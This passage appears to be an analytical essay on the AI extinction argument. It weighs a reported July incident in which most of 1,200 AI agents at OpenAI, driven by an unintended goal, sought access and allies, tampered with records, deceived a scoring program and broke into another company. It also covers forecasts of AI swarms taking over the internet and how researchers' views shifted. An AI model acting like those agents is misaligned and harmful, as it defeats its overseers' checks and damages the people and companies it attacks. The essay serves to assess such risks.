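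The question of whether AI research could sustain itself is fairly comparable to the one physicists faced in early 1939. They had seen fission but had not yet measured how many neutrons it released, so they did not know whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. AI researchers know that AI speeds up their work, but they have only a rough idea of whether the speedup is large enough.

The comparison holds only up to that point. In 1939 the neutron count was the main unknown about the chain reaction, and everyone knew what a large explosion would do to a city. If someone proved tomorrow that AI research could sustain itself, people would still disagree about what goals the resulting systems would have and whether they could kill everyone. On that last question, the argument about AI is closer to the argument about atomic bombs in 1914, when they existed only in H. G. Wells's novel.

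### Parts without an equation

A formula relating separate quantities let Frisch and Peierls predict an explosion that nobody had seen. Anyone could use it to calculate how much an error in one quantity would change the prediction.

One can also multiply the probabilities of the four steps to AI extinction, but the measurements so far come from systems less capable than the ones the argument concerns. In July, 700 of 1,200 agents joined an attack, but that doesn't justify giving the third step a probability of 58%. Those agents were particular models with broken tasks, and a more capable system might behave better or worse.

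People can establish a mechanism without an equation if they observe its parts working together. The health officials who traced SARS cases back to the Beijing laboratory did not need a formula to know that a leak could start an outbreak. Investigators of the July attack could likewise trace some parts of the AI argument through a single chain of events. An unintended goal led agents to seek access and allies, then to tamper with records, and then to break into another company.

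That establishes a mechanism for break-ins. Anyone defending the extinction claim still needs further links that nobody has observed, even on a small scale. Of the four things RAND's team thought an AI would need, the July agents showed only a trace of one, deception, which they aimed at a scoring program. They were still running on OpenAI's own computers. The case for SARS was easier to extend because doctors already knew how diseases spread through populations. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a break-in by software grows into a catastrophe.

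In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of this kind "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. People will be able to check part of this forecast by September 2027, although a swarm could have the capability and never use it. Even if such a takeover happened, nearly everyone would survive it.

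### Who has changed their mind

LeCun, Huang and Marcus, the best-known people to dismiss the risk of extinction, all spoke after the July attack and kept their positions. Many people who were already worried had no need to change theirs either. Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes such estimates as views that leading figures have voiced for years.

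The clearest shift came from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's non-profit, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He had never been sceptical of the danger, so what changed was mostly how soon he thought it might come. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was also taken aback by what she found at OpenAI. On the blog Planned Obsolescence she called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

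Events in 2026 could count against Christiano's expectation of gradual progress. The July attack doesn't supply the missing step that Marcus asked for, so he can accept all of METR's report without contradicting his view. LeCun can't do this as easily, because he offered an explanation of the attack, and the agents' reasoning is evidence against it.
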